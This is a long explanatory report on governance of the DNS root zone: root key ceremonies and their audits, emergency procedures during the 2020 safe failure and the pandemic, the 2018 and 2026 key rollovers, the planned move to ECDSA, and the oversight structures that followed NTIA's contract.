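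An outside accounting firm audits PTI's management of the root key every year. IANA's *Audit Programs* lists sixteen audits going back to June 2010. The latest, for the year to 30 November 2025, was the sixteenth in a row without an exception, according to IANA (2026). RSM US LLP did the audit for the year to November 2023, according to an ICANN press release reposted by Publicnow (2024). Verisign has a separate audit of its work with the ZSK, which Grant Thornton did for 2025.

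The audit record is good, but it covers a fairly narrow question. ICANN's management asserts that its controls worked, and the auditors give an opinion on whether that assertion is fair. They use general accounting criteria for security, availability and "processing integrity", meaning that the system did what it should, accurately and with authorisation. The report for 2023 covers the system from the start of a ceremony to its close and excludes Equinix's control of the building. The auditors offer "reasonable assurance" and warn that people can make mistakes or get round controls. The public report does not list the tests they ran. The criteria also do not cover whether ICANN should be choosing the volunteers, or whether both sites should be in the United States.

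An exception to the ceremony script can be a faulty card or a safe that will not open. When one occurs, the administrator consults the internal witness, who records it, and then decides what to do. For the auditors, a faulty card that staff handled and documented properly may be evidence that the controls work. The April 2025 ceremony had no exceptions, which pleased the crypto officer who wrote for LACNIC because it was the first such ceremony in the officer's two years in the role.

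### The charge of theatre

The Internet Governance Project called the volunteers' role theatre before the first ceremony, and the details partly support that charge. Participants read out words such as "dinosaur" and "telephone" to confirm a file that PTI has already checked with Verisign. Volunteers fly in with keys to boxes that ICANN owns and can break open, and they retrieve cards whose PIN is public.

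The ceremony's defenders mostly accept that it is a performance but argue that it is a useful one. Wessels gives two main reasons for holding ceremonies, first to let everyone witness the process and second to produce the signatures. IANA expects crypto officers to vouch to the wider technical community that the ceremonies were satisfactory, which is close to Burkov's view of the officers as witnesses. Martinez Cagnazzo calls the ceremony "almost ritualistic" and thinks the ritual helps bring together colleagues who often disagree.

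Their reply is convincing where the worry is secret misuse. Because the script is fixed, outsiders know what should happen next and can notice when something else does. PTI also publishes everything, including its mistakes, which an organisation that only wanted to look good probably wouldn't do. The volunteers add a check that cameras cannot, because they handle their own sealed bags and can refuse to go on if a bag looks wrong. Some of the steps are redundant, but they add little time because the ceremonies take only four afternoons a year.

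These safeguards do little against open pressure on ICANN. If an American court ordered it to use the key in some new way, the officers could walk out and the cameras could record it, but the recording would do little to reassure a foreign government worried about such an order.

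## When key holders cannot attend or a key share is lost

For ten years ICANN's staff held every root key ceremony on the planned day and never needed the following day, which they kept in reserve. Then in February 2020 the staff could not open one of their safes, and at the next ceremony, in April, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home.

### The safe that would not open

ICANN had scheduled its fortieth ceremony for Wednesday 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, to sign Verisign's keys for April to June. The day before, staff began replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. The first replacement went smoothly. Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions at ICANN and is president of PTI, writes in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that the second lock accepted the combination, but its bolt did not move.

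The staff first had to consider whether somebody had entered the combination incorrectly, which is easy to do with these locks. They couldn't see inside to find out what had broken. The manufacturer's remedy for a failed lock is to drill it out, so they hired a locksmith.

IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) mentioned the duplicate site in Culpeper, Virginia, as a fallback. But crypto officers serve at only one site, so those who had flown to California had no keys to the boxes in Virginia, and moving the ceremony would have required a different group. Three officers agreed to stay on instead. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the three, the drilling was meant to take a few hours. It took about 20, over Friday and Saturday, partly because it set off anti-burglary mechanisms in the lock. The ceremony took place on Saturday evening, three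 days late. Internet users noticed nothing because the existing signatures were valid into April.

A safe will not keep out the organisation that owns it if a locksmith can open it in 20 hours. Davies fairly openly acknowledges this in the slides, which describe undetected access as "what we are primarily designing against", because ICANN can replace the root key once it knows that someone has got in. Drilling through a safe is slow, loud and hard to hide if someone outside the organisation is in a position to notice. ICANN has already invited available volunteers to watch such maintenance, and it later revised the procedure to make the work more transparent.

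### A ceremony without the volunteers

ICANN planned to hold the next ceremony in Culpeper on 23 April, to sign the keys Verisign would use from July to September. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020), a message to a mailing list for DNS operators, reported that by the end of March some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. If nobody could sign the keys by July, validating resolvers would start rejecting answers.

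ICANN's board met on 16 April to approve a contingency plan. The minutes, published by ICANN (2020), rank four options from best to worst:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three crypto officers in the room.
2. Find a date that suited all three of the Culpeper officers who lived in the United States.
3. Hold it in El Segundo with only staff from the Los Angeles area.
4. Stop signing the root zone, and persuade resolver operators all over the world to switch off validation in time.

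The second option would have been impossible in 2010, when Culpeper had only two American officers. By 2020, enough of its officers lived in the United States to activate an HSM without anyone from abroad. The minutes list travel and illness as the risks of this option, but do not mention how an all-American quorum might look to other countries.

The board reserved the fourth option for itself because that option carried a high risk of widespread outages and of destroying trust in DNSSEC. In practice, ICANN had already settled on the third. According to the minutes, ICANN had "expressly designed" the sites to allow staff-only ceremonies in an emergency. The staff still needed the officers' smart cards, which were in locked deposit boxes. They could ask the officers to send their box keys, or they could drill the boxes, as they had once done for two officers who resigned.

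Both ideas drew objections on the mailing list. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) warned that accessing the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole volunteer system. Davies replied that confidence should not depend on the volunteers alone, since ICANN also had outside auditors and published its footage, software and logs.

Warren Kumari (2020) raised a more awkward problem in the same thread. Even if everyone watches the staff drill the boxes on camera and sees nothing improper, the staff then fit new locks and, once the cameras are off, still have what he called "a big pile-o-keys". Numbered seals on the boxes would not help much if the people with the keys also signed the seals. Robert Kisteleki (2020) agreed that nobody could prove good conduct in those circumstances and that some trust was unavoidable. He also observed that an officer's key now seemed to be "optional".

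ICANN avoided drilling the boxes by having four of El Segundo's seven officers, one more than the HSM required, send their box keys to four different staff members in Los Angeles. According to IANA's description, quoted in The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), each officer wrapped the key in opaque material and put it in a tamper-evident bag. The bag stayed shut until the ceremony so that the officer could watch it being opened and check the key's condition. Afterwards, four staff members were to courier the keys back separately.

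Seven people attended, all employees of ICANN or PTI. The independent auditor, who would normally have been in the room, watched online. The officers joined a private video call and could interrupt. ICANN also had to make sure it could get into the building, because the data centre's operator or the authorities could have closed it. ICANN discussed special guidance with the US government, and The Register reported that IANA needed a waiver to use the space.

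The officers' consent still mattered to some extent, since four of them chose to post their keys, but they did so knowing that ICANN had considered drilling. Once the keys arrived, the staff held everything they needed. An officer who saw something wrong on the screen could complain, but could no longer stop the ceremony by walking out with a key.

### Nine months of signatures

Nobody knew when the next normal ceremony would be possible, so ICANN decided to sign further ahead. The board planned for two quarters, but ICANN extended this to three after hearing from the volunteers. The signatures made on 23 April covered July 2020 to March 2021.

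Since nobody can withdraw a signature, ICANN kept the later batches and gave them to Verisign quarter by quarter, handing over the last one on 16 November (Pavez, 2020). The written policy now allows this as an exception to the general rule that no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. IANA explains that in an emergency PTI may make signatures that expire later, but must store them securely and not release them until they fall within the limit. PTI, Verisign and the executives of both must agree. The policy does not require the crypto officers' agreement, though PTI would normally need three of them to activate the HSM.

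Signing ahead reduced the risk of an outage but left the officers with little leverage. PTI did not need them again until about February 2021. If they had discovered serious misconduct in May 2020 and all resigned, ICANN could have kept the root zone signed until April 2021 with the signatures it had stored.

The disruption lasted much longer than nine months. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 46* (2022) still describes the August 2022 ceremony as having "minimal in-person participation", and *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) attributes delays to the second replacement of the root key to the travel restrictions.

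Davies concluded that spreading the key holders around the world, which makes collusion harder, is "basically your worst enemy" when they have to come together in a crisis. The slides include the option of opening more sites, but each site would need protection and would go unused for longer between ceremonies, giving an intruder more time. Another idea was a standby root key that resolvers would already trust. ICANN would have to guard it just as well as the main key and keep it somewhere else, so that it could not lose both in one disaster. A third idea was to share control electronically instead of relying on travel. By November 2026, PTI was still alternating between the same two American sites.

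### What the emergency procedure allows

The current rules are in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), dated 3 October 2025. They cover the main emergencies as follows:

| Emergency | What PTI may do |
|---|---|
| Crypto officers cannot come, but a site is usable | Postpone if the signatures will last. Otherwise get the officers to send their box keys, or drill the boxes on film and with attestations |
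| Neither site is usable | Create a temporary root key in an HSM somewhere else, sign Verisign's keys with it and publish it as a new trust anchor |
| Every HSM has failed, but the backups and the recovery key share holders are available | Rebuild the existing root key |
| Every HSM has failed and the share holders are unavailable | Create a temporary root key |
| A long interruption looks likely | Sign extra quarters in advance and hold the signatures back |

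PTI must tell the crypto officers about an upcoming emergency ceremony, but it doesn't need their permission. The emergency procedure doesn't define "unavailable". The procedure applies when unforeseen events beyond PTI's control prevent a normal signing in time, and a boycott by the officers could arguably count as such an event. If so, PTI could treat officers who refused on principle the same way as officers who were ill.

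Similarly, if the share holders all refused to help, PTI could start again with a new key, much as Burkov suggested.

Creating a temporary key would be of limited use at first. Resolvers would reject its signatures until their operators installed the key themselves or got it through a software update. Automatic key updates would not work, because PTI could not use the old key to authenticate the new one. Under the procedure, PTI would publish the new key and, if necessary, coordinate with ICANN's communications team.

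Drilling the officers' boxes is the more powerful override because it lets PTI use the real root key, which resolvers already accept. If the officers refused to attend, PTI would have to either wait or break into the boxes on film. A filmed break-in would embarrass ICANN and warn resolver operators and foreign governments that something was wrong. The officers therefore make it difficult to use the key secretly and make open misuse easy to notice, but they could not block a signing for long.

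The officers are also less useful as an alarm once PTI has drilled the boxes. Under the procedure, PTI hands out new box keys when enough officers can attend again, and until then the staff have Kumari's pile. If the officers were staying away in protest, PTI might not hand out new keys until ICANN had chosen replacements.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had no override when it needed one. In the autumn of 2025, it held a month-long online election for seven posts using Helios, a voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts to produce a result. According to the association's announcement, reposted by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, this was to stop any two trustees from fixing the outcome or reading people's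 votes.

One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his private key, which made the result impossible to recover. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", abandoned the count and began a new election on 21 November, due to finish on 20 December. According to DIGIT, it lowered the threshold to two of three trustees and promised them written instructions. Yung resigned, and CyberMaterial (2025) reported that Michel Abdalla would replace him.

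Suppose, for illustration, that each trustee has a 5% chance of losing the key and a separate 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. If all three must take part, the chance of being locked out is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance that all three are dishonest is only 1 in 8,000. If any two are enough, it takes two lost keys to block the count and two dishonest trustees to corrupt it, so each risk is about 0.7%. Lowering the threshold from three to two therefore makes a lockout about twenty times less likely and a successful conspiracy nearly sixty times more likely. That tradeoff is probably good for a learned society, but it might not be for parties who expect each other to cheat.

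The two organisations also stood to lose very different things. The encrypted ballots were useless without the missing key, but the IACR could ask its members to vote again, with a month's delay and some embarrassment. An emergency copy of the decryption key would have avoided that, but whoever held the copy could have read the votes. ICANN could not have made internet users wait a month in July 2020, so it had good reason to want an override, even one that its volunteers disliked.

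The override is a problem because the power to invoke it belongs to ICANN, the organisation the volunteers are supposed to check. ICANN consulted widely in 2020 and chose the less drastic method, but its own board made the decision and its own staff carried it out.

Raising the threshold would not stop PTI from drilling the boxes in an emergency. If PTI needed all seven officers at a site instead of three, a single absence would be enough to create that emergency. Someone who distrusts the operator would be better protected by a vote on whether an emergency exists, or by a guaranteed delay before drilling, than by a requirement for four more keys.

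## Replacing the root key: the 2018 and 2026 rollovers

PTI can drill open safe deposit boxes when the volunteers who hold the keys are absent, but it cannot update other people's resolvers. To replace the root key, it needs thousands of operators to adopt a new trust anchor before the old key stops signing. The root key has been replaced twice, and few users noticed either time, though nobody could tell beforehand how many resolvers were ready.

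IANA calls the first root key KSK-2010 and its successors KSK-2017 and KSK-2024. The first two each served for about eight years. Most DNSSEC keys last a few months, or a year or two at most, according to *Rolling the root key* (2026) by Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

### The old key signs the new one

StJohns (2007), in *Trust Anchor Update*, set out the standard method for changing a trust anchor automatically. Engineers usually call it by its number, RFC 5011. At the root it works like this:

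1. PTI generates a new key, and Verisign adds the public half to the set of keys in the root zone. The old key still signs the set.
2. A resolver that follows RFC 5011 notices the new key, checks the old key's signature and starts a timer. If the new key is still there after 30 days, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors and now trusts both keys.
3. The new key takes over the signing. The old key stays in the set but no longer signs it.
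4. Verisign publishes the old key with a mark that revokes it, and resolvers delete it from their trust anchors.
5. The old key leaves the root zone.

Each resolver's 30 days start only when it first sees the new key. An attacker can delay that moment by replaying an older set of keys whose signature has not yet expired. Hardaker calculates safe waiting times in a draft for the IETF and concludes that they are "much longer than intuition would suggest". The minimum is more than seven weeks at the root, where signatures last 21 days, and PTI has waited for over a year.

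PTI can undo every step before the revocation. It can withdraw a new key that causes trouble, or return to signing with the old key after the switch, because resolvers still trust the old key. Revocation is final because a resolver that sees it drops the old key at once. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) confirms that it is normal practice to make spare signatures in case a change has to be paused or reversed, as PTI did at ceremony 63. The crypto officers help make all the versions in one session, so ICANN can choose between them later without calling the officers back.

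Wessels, in *KSK Rollover Post-Analysis*, lists the dates of the first rollover, and IANA gives those of the second:

| Step | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| PTI or ICANN generates the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| New key appears in the root zone | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers following RFC 5011 start to trust it | About 10 August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
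| New key takes over | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Revocation of the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Removal of the old key | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

### What a thief could do with the old key

The method assumes that only PTI can sign with the old key. A thief with a working copy could add their own key to the set, sign the set and send it to a resolver. The resolver could not tell the thief's key from a genuine replacement from PTI, so it would start its timer as usual.

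The 30-day wait gives some protection. If the resolver receives a genuine set of keys without the thief's key, the timer stops and has to start again, so the thief would need to control what that resolver receives for a month. But once the resolver has accepted the thief's key, revoking the stolen one does not help, because the thief's key is itself a trust anchor.

The method in RFC 5011 protects a zone with *N* trusted keys against the compromise of *N* − 1 of them, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action* (2013), which announced the RFC's approval as a full standard. The root has had one trusted key for most of its history, so *N* − 1 is zero. If that key were stolen, operators would have to get the replacement some other way, such as from a software update or by typing it in.

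If one of two trusted keys were stolen, PTI could revoke it and use the other. This is one reason for the long gap between publishing KSK-2024 and using it. IANA aims to keep each new key on standby for about two years so that it can switch early if necessary. The standby key is more useful against a mathematical attack on the old key than against theft, because PTI keeps both keys at the same two sites. Once KSK-2017 has been revoked, the root will again have only one trusted key until resolvers accept the next.

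### The switch that ICANN postponed

ICANN originally planned the first switch for October 2017. Nobody had used RFC 5011 at the root before, and engineers preparing for the change found bugs in resolvers' implementations of it. Duane Wessels of Verisign writes in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that there was also no way to tell whether resolvers had picked up the new key, so he began drafting a method for checking in late 2015. A resolver using his method, now RFC 8145, sends the root servers a query containing the identifying numbers of its trust anchors.

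The signals that began arriving in the months before the switch were confusing. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key one moment and only the old one the next, which can happen when several resolvers share an address. ICANN postponed the switch on 27 September 2017, two weeks before it was due.

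The delay caused little disruption because KSK-2010 could keep signing. ICANN and Verisign spent the extra year contacting developers who had forgotten to put the new key in their software and operators whose resolvers did not seem to be using it. The switch went ahead on 11 October 2018.

ICANN judged the 2018 rollover "an overwhelming success" with "no significant outages", as quoted in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). The paper is an independent study of the whole process, although Wessels was one of its seven authors. It also found that end users had no major problems, but it found plenty to improve for next time. The few visible failures included one at a medium-sized internet provider in Ireland, according to ESNOG's *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS*, a set of slides for Spanish network operators.

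The rollover led to an unexpected surge in requests to the root servers for the root's keys. Verisign's root servers received roughly 15 million of these requests a day before the switch and about 75 million afterwards. The number rose again after the revocation in January 2019, which everyone involved had expected to be uneventful. By 21 March the servers were receiving 1.15 billion a day, nearly 7% of their normal traffic, according to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019). ICANN will be watching for a repeat after 11 January.

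### The abandoned key of 2023

ICANN had planned to change the root key every three years, which would have put the second switch in 2021. The pandemic kept the volunteers away, and normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022. PTI then generated a new key, KSK-2023, on 27 April 2023. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that PTI copied the key to the second site on 19 July.

KSK-2023 never signed anything. The HSMs holding it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, and a key that would not come into use for years would have outlasted the hardware. PTI bought HSMs from a different manufacturer and generated KSK-2024 on them a year later. The volunteers had attended two ceremonies for the key that PTI discarded. This did no harm, since resolvers had not started to rely on KSK-2023, but the rollover was delayed again. The delay resulted from a supplier's decision about its product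 line, which no threshold of key holders could have prevented.

KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned. It had also received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry.

The known failures were small and somewhat random. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, described an administrator whose validating mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, had been unable to look up signed domains since that Sunday, so email was piling up. Someone else reported that the firmware of an ASUS router contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever validation was on. Two days after the switch, nobody had reported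 a problem on the main mailing list for DNS operators.

### Counting resolvers and counting users

In July 2026, Wessels and Arends reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending RFC 8145 signals trusted KSK-2024. Adoption had jumped in February 2025, exactly 30 days after the key first appeared, and the adoption curve closely matched that of the first rollover. About 3.5% of the resolvers still listed KSK-2010, seven years after its revocation.

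This method counts each resolver equally, whether it serves millions of people or a single laptop. It also misses every resolver that doesn't send the signal. When one resolver forwards its queries through another, the signal may appear to the root server to come from the wrong machine.

Huston tried to count users instead. APNIC runs online advertisements containing a small script, which makes the viewer's browser try to load tiny images from specially constructed names. Some resolvers recognise these names and deliberately return an error for one of each pair, depending on which keys they trust. This is RFC 8509, the "sentinel" test. For a given key the results should be:

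| The user's resolver | "Key is trusted" name | "Key is not trusted" name |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the test and trusts the key | Works | Fails |
| Supports the test but does not trust the key | Fails | Works |
| Does not support the test | Works | Works |

Huston first used KSK-2017, which every working resolver must have trusted at the time, to identify users whose resolvers supported the test. He then repeated the test with KSK-2024. In April 2026, slightly fewer than half of those users, or 17% of all users behind validating resolvers, appeared to have resolvers that trusted the new key. When he added the fourth name to make the test stricter, the figure fell to 12%, and another 7% appeared to be behind resolvers that did not trust the key.

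He thought this improbable and blamed the error code. A resolver that fails the test returns the same error as one that has broken down, so the user's device tries another resolver if it has one, and may get a normal answer. Some browsers also stop before loading all the images. He concluded that "we just don't know" whether resolvers had learned the new key.

The two results have different denominators, so they do not contradict each other, but the signals from resolvers better predicted the rollover's effect. APNIC estimates that 35% of internet users are behind validating resolvers. If anywhere near half of those users had lacked the new key, there would have been widespread outages on the evening of 11 October.

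After the 2018 switch, Huston used a second, simpler measurement, a count of the users behind validating resolvers. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) explains that this count gives an idea of what happened, whereas the sentinel test was meant to predict it.

Individuals could also test their own resolvers. Cloudflare's *The keys to the Internet change on October 11, 2026* (2026), published five days before the switch, explains how to do this with the sentinel test.

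### A new signing algorithm

The next rollover will be harder, because ICANN also wants to change the type of key. The root has used RSA since 2010. In February 2026 ICANN proposed moving to ECDSA, a newer method that produces much shorter signatures and is already more common than RSA among signed zones. PTI plans to generate the first ECDSA root key, KSK-2027, on 30 April 2027, a day after deleting KSK-2017. The RSA key would be retired in 2029.

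For about two years the root would carry both kinds of signature, so that resolvers without the new trust anchor could go on using the old one. Carrying both makes replies longer, and root servers try to keep each reply below 1,232 bytes. If a longer reply arrives truncated, the resolver has to ask again over a slower type of connection. To make room, ICANN wants Verisign to shorten its RSA zone signing key from 2,048 bits to 1,536. Even then, Verisign expects 1–5% of replies to be too long.

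ICANN received twelve responses, and the shorter key drew the most criticism. Critics pointed out that it would provide only 90 to 96 bits of security, down from about 112. Each lost bit halves the work of breaking a key, so the shorter one would be about 65,000 to 4 million times easier to break. ICANN replied that each key is exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time for an attack with current capabilities. Its security advisory committee agreed, but wanted an independent estimate of what an attack would cost. ICANN decided the existing argument was enough.

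Several people, including Michael StJohns, who wrote RFC 5011, proposed changing Verisign's key to ECDSA first, which would avoid the need for a weaker RSA key. ICANN accepted that well-maintained resolvers would probably handle the change. But the arrangement would break an existing standard, and ICANN did not want to use the root zone to find out how older resolvers would behave.

StJohns and another respondent also worried that someone who obtained an old set of spare signatures might be able to replay it after the root had moved to newer signatures. One critic called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN answered that it already stores such signatures securely and took the concern "under advisement", which would do little to reassure someone who distrusts ICANN.

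The argument about timing matters more to relying parties. Some respondents wanted ICANN to keep the old key in the root zone until signals from resolvers showed that few still depended on it. The security committee suggested a similar test for ending the two-year overlap. ICANN refused both proposals because the signals had been unreliable in the first rollover, when dependence on the old key seemed to fall after its revocation but traffic then gradually rose again. It also wanted to allow time for operators who install keys by hand. However, it promised to publish criteria for delaying a stage.

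ICANN made no structural changes to the plan. It noted that it had heard nothing from resolver developers or operators, and said it would ask for their views.

### How much choice operators have

Nobody can order operators to accept a new root key, but most of them never make a decision about it. Arends lists four widely used resolver programs that now include KSK-2024. One of them, Unbound, added it in August 2024, five months before the key appeared in the root zone. Three of the four also follow RFC 5011 by default. The fourth, PowerDNS Recursor, doesn't use RFC 5011, so its users need a software update or must add the key themselves. When IANA published the new trust anchor, it asked software vendors and package maintainers to start distributing it. Developers can verify the signature on the trust anchor file, but the certificate for doing that also comes from ICANN.

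An operator who objected to KSK-2024 had 21 months to act between its publication and its first use, but the options were poor. Refusing the new key would have cut the operator's own customers off from most of the internet once cached answers expired, without affecting anyone else. Switching off validation would have kept them online but unprotected. The operator could also have gone back to collecting keys separately for .org, .se and other signed domains, as people did before 2010, but that would have taken a lot of work.

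Refusal would be more effective if many operators did it together, or if the developers of the main resolver programs left a new key out and disabled automatic acceptance. ICANN could then switch keys only by causing the outages it has worked hard to avoid. The events of 2017 suggest that it would back down well before that point. It delayed the change for a year because of confusing signals from a fairly small group of resolvers, even though nobody was refusing the new key.

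## What United States oversight consisted of and what replaced it

Resolver operators can refuse a new root key, but they have no say in what the root zone contains. Until 1 October 2016, every change to the zone had to go through NTIA, the one outside body that could stop it. NTIA could also give ICANN's job of running the IANA functions to another organization. The power to stop changes ended when NTIA let its contract with ICANN lapse. ICANN's own community received a slower way to replace the operator, along with some powers over ICANN that NTIA never had.

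### A new server for .se, before October 2016

Suppose the Swedish registry had added a name server for .se and wanted the root zone to list it. Slides published by NTIA (2014) show how the change would have gone through:

1. The registry sent its request to the IANA staff at ICANN, who reviewed it and ran technical checks.
2. ICANN sent NTIA an automated, digitally signed email that summarised the change, certified that ICANN had followed its procedures and asked for authorisation.
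3. NTIA checked that the email was secure and complete. It then authorised Verisign to make the change, either by email or through a web system introduced in 2010.
4. Verisign ran its own checks, published the new root zone and told NTIA and ICANN which version contained the change.
5. ICANN told the registry.

NTIA looked for a certificate from ICANN about ICANN's own conduct. It did not test the new server or ask whether Sweden needed it, and it called its involvement "judgment free with regards to content". In November 2014 it received 47 requests to change the root zone file and answered each within 24 hours.

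To create a top-level domain or transfer one to a different manager, ICANN first had to send NTIA a report. NTIA checked that the report was complete and free of errors before the ordinary procedure could begin. It received 22 such requests in the same month.

### What NTIA could have done

NTIA could refuse a change under its contract with ICANN, but it had never done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016). Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, a running account of the process, also found no record of a refusal.

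Verisign maintained the root zone file under a separate cooperative agreement with NTIA. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, pointed out in a comment on CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014) that NTIA could therefore have bypassed ICANN and instructed Verisign directly. He believed that NTIA had overridden ICANN, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts.

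The government's larger power was to choose another operator. The IANA contract cost the government nothing and ran for a fixed term. NTIA first gave the contract to ICANN in 2000 without a competition, then invited competing bids in 2012 and chose ICANN again. The Congressional Research Service explains that the internet community saw the contract as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt, failed at the job or fell under the control of a single interest.

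NTIA could make a very large threat and perform a very small routine check, but it had almost no powers in between. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016), Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, told senators that the government could not reject ICANN's budget or remove a member of its board.

### The same change today

PTI's staff now handle the request from .se, and ICANN's system passes it straight to Verisign. Under ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), Verisign may run its own technical checks. If it finds a problem, it tells ICANN, which consults the registry and decides whether to go ahead. If ICANN confirms the change, Verisign must make it.

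In 2016, ICANN and Verisign tested the shorter procedure by running a copy of the system without NTIA's approval step alongside the real one. After 90 days they had found no unexplained differences between the root zone files, according to Digital Watch. The test was a sensible check for software faults, and it confirmed that NTIA's approval changed little in normal times. It could not show how much the loss of NTIA's veto might matter in a dispute, because a veto that nobody uses has no effect on the file.

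Verisign can now question a change on technical grounds but cannot block one that ICANN insists on, except to comply with the law. In that case it may suspend its services, which the agreement says can include "delaying, denying, deleting, freezing, or transferring the Root Zone File". The clause covers the laws of any government, but Verisign is an American company, so an American court would have the most obvious jurisdiction over it. A court order could therefore still affect the root zone after NTIA's contract ended.

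The Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement between ICANN and Verisign dates from 28 September 2016. It lasts eight years and renews automatically. Verisign announced its renewal on 20 October 2024. ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) gives priority to urgent repairs for top-level domains with minor faults. It also requires ICANN and Verisign to test their continuity plans together at least every other year.

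Swedish respondents to NTIA's 2008 inquiry worried that Verisign, which says it has held the role since 1993, would be hard to replace. On paper, replacing it is no longer hard. Either side can start a handover once the agreement is five years old, and ICANN can start one earlier if, for example, Verisign misses three key ceremonies in a row. ICANN must then hold a public tender. The steps with time limits add up to about 280 days, not counting the time needed to draft the tender, and Verisign can stop work 365 days after the notice. If no suitable bidder comes forward, ICANN must try to do the job itself temporarily.

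### PTI and its reviewers

ICANN set up PTI, an affiliate it controls, in August 2016. PTI took over ICANN's role as operator, and ICANN took over the job of supervising the operator from NTIA. A contract between ICANN and PTI sets service levels for the work on domain names.

A parent company supervising its own subsidiary is not much of a check, so the plan added three outside groups:

- The *Customer Standing Committee* monitors whether PTI meets its service levels. Its members come mainly from the domain registries, which are the first to notice if PTI handles requests badly.
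- *IANA Naming Function Reviews* look at PTI's performance more broadly, roughly every five years. Each review has its own team drawn from ICANN's various communities.
- The *Root Zone Evolution Review Committee* advises ICANN's board on major changes to the way the root zone works. It does not examine individual requests. Verisign must provide an expert to take part.

The first two have recently become a little less frequent or less closely watched. The NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the ASO Community on the Approval Action Decision Period* (2026), from the body that represents the regional internet address registries, describes amendments that ICANN's board approved in May. The five years between reviews of PTI will now run from the end of the previous review instead of its beginning. Reviews of the Customer Standing Committee's effectiveness will happen every five years instead of every three.

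The reviews can also lead to PTI's replacement. A review can recommend setting up a working group on separation, which can propose moving the naming functions to another operator. ICANN's board can reject either recommendation. The community can then make the board reconsider and, if that fails, take the matter to mediation and an independent review panel. To replace the operator, NTIA only had to wait for its contract to expire and pick a different bidder.

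The organisations responsible for internet addresses and technical standards have more direct control. The five regional address registries signed their own service agreement with ICANN in June 2016, and the IETF added to its existing agreement. ICANN subcontracts the work under both agreements to PTI.

### The Empowered Community

NTIA could not touch ICANN's budget or board, but a new body called the Empowered Community can. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) define it as a California nonprofit association with five members, which they call decisional participants:

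- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional address registries
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for the managers of domains such as .se
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for people concerned with domains such as .com, including registries, businesses and noncommercial users
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for ordinary internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments.

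The association has no staff or property, and its official address is ICANN's own office. It formally appoints 15 of ICANN's 16 voting directors, all except the president, but it has to accept the people whom the nominating bodies put forward. Its real power lies in rejecting decisions and removing directors:

| Action | Participants who must support it | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 3 of 5 | 1 |
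| Reject a budget, a strategic or operating plan, or a change to PTI's governance | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove one of the eight directors chosen by the Nominating Committee | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove a director nominated by a single participant | That participant alone, by a three-quarters majority | Not applicable |
| Remove the whole board except the president | 4 of 5 | 1 |

Participants who do not respond count as abstaining. Where an action needs the support of four participants, two abstentions block it, as do two objections. If governments abstain, the other four must all agree. Where three are enough, two objections still block the action, but it takes three abstentions to do so.

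Governments also lose their vote when the community challenges a board decision based on their own unanimous advice. Three supporters are then enough where the rules normally require four. For a recall of the whole board, this exception applies only if an independent panel has found that the board broke ICANN's rules in following the advice.

The community must approve changes to the "fundamental" bylaws, which include the rules on PTI's reviewers. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) records that every participant except the governments approved this year's amendments.

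Rejecting a decision can take 70 days. An individual has 21 days to persuade one participant to take up a petition, as ALAC did in May 2026 (ALAC, *Rejection Action Petition Notice*, 2026). That participant then has seven days to find another supporter, or two more if it wants to recall the board. A public discussion and a decision period can take 21 days each. The bylaws provide for a caretaker budget, so IANA still has money if a budget is rejected.

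The community can enforce its decisions, though. It can sue ICANN, which has agreed not to argue that the community lacks legal standing. Before taking a seat, each director signs a resignation letter that takes effect automatically if the community removes them.

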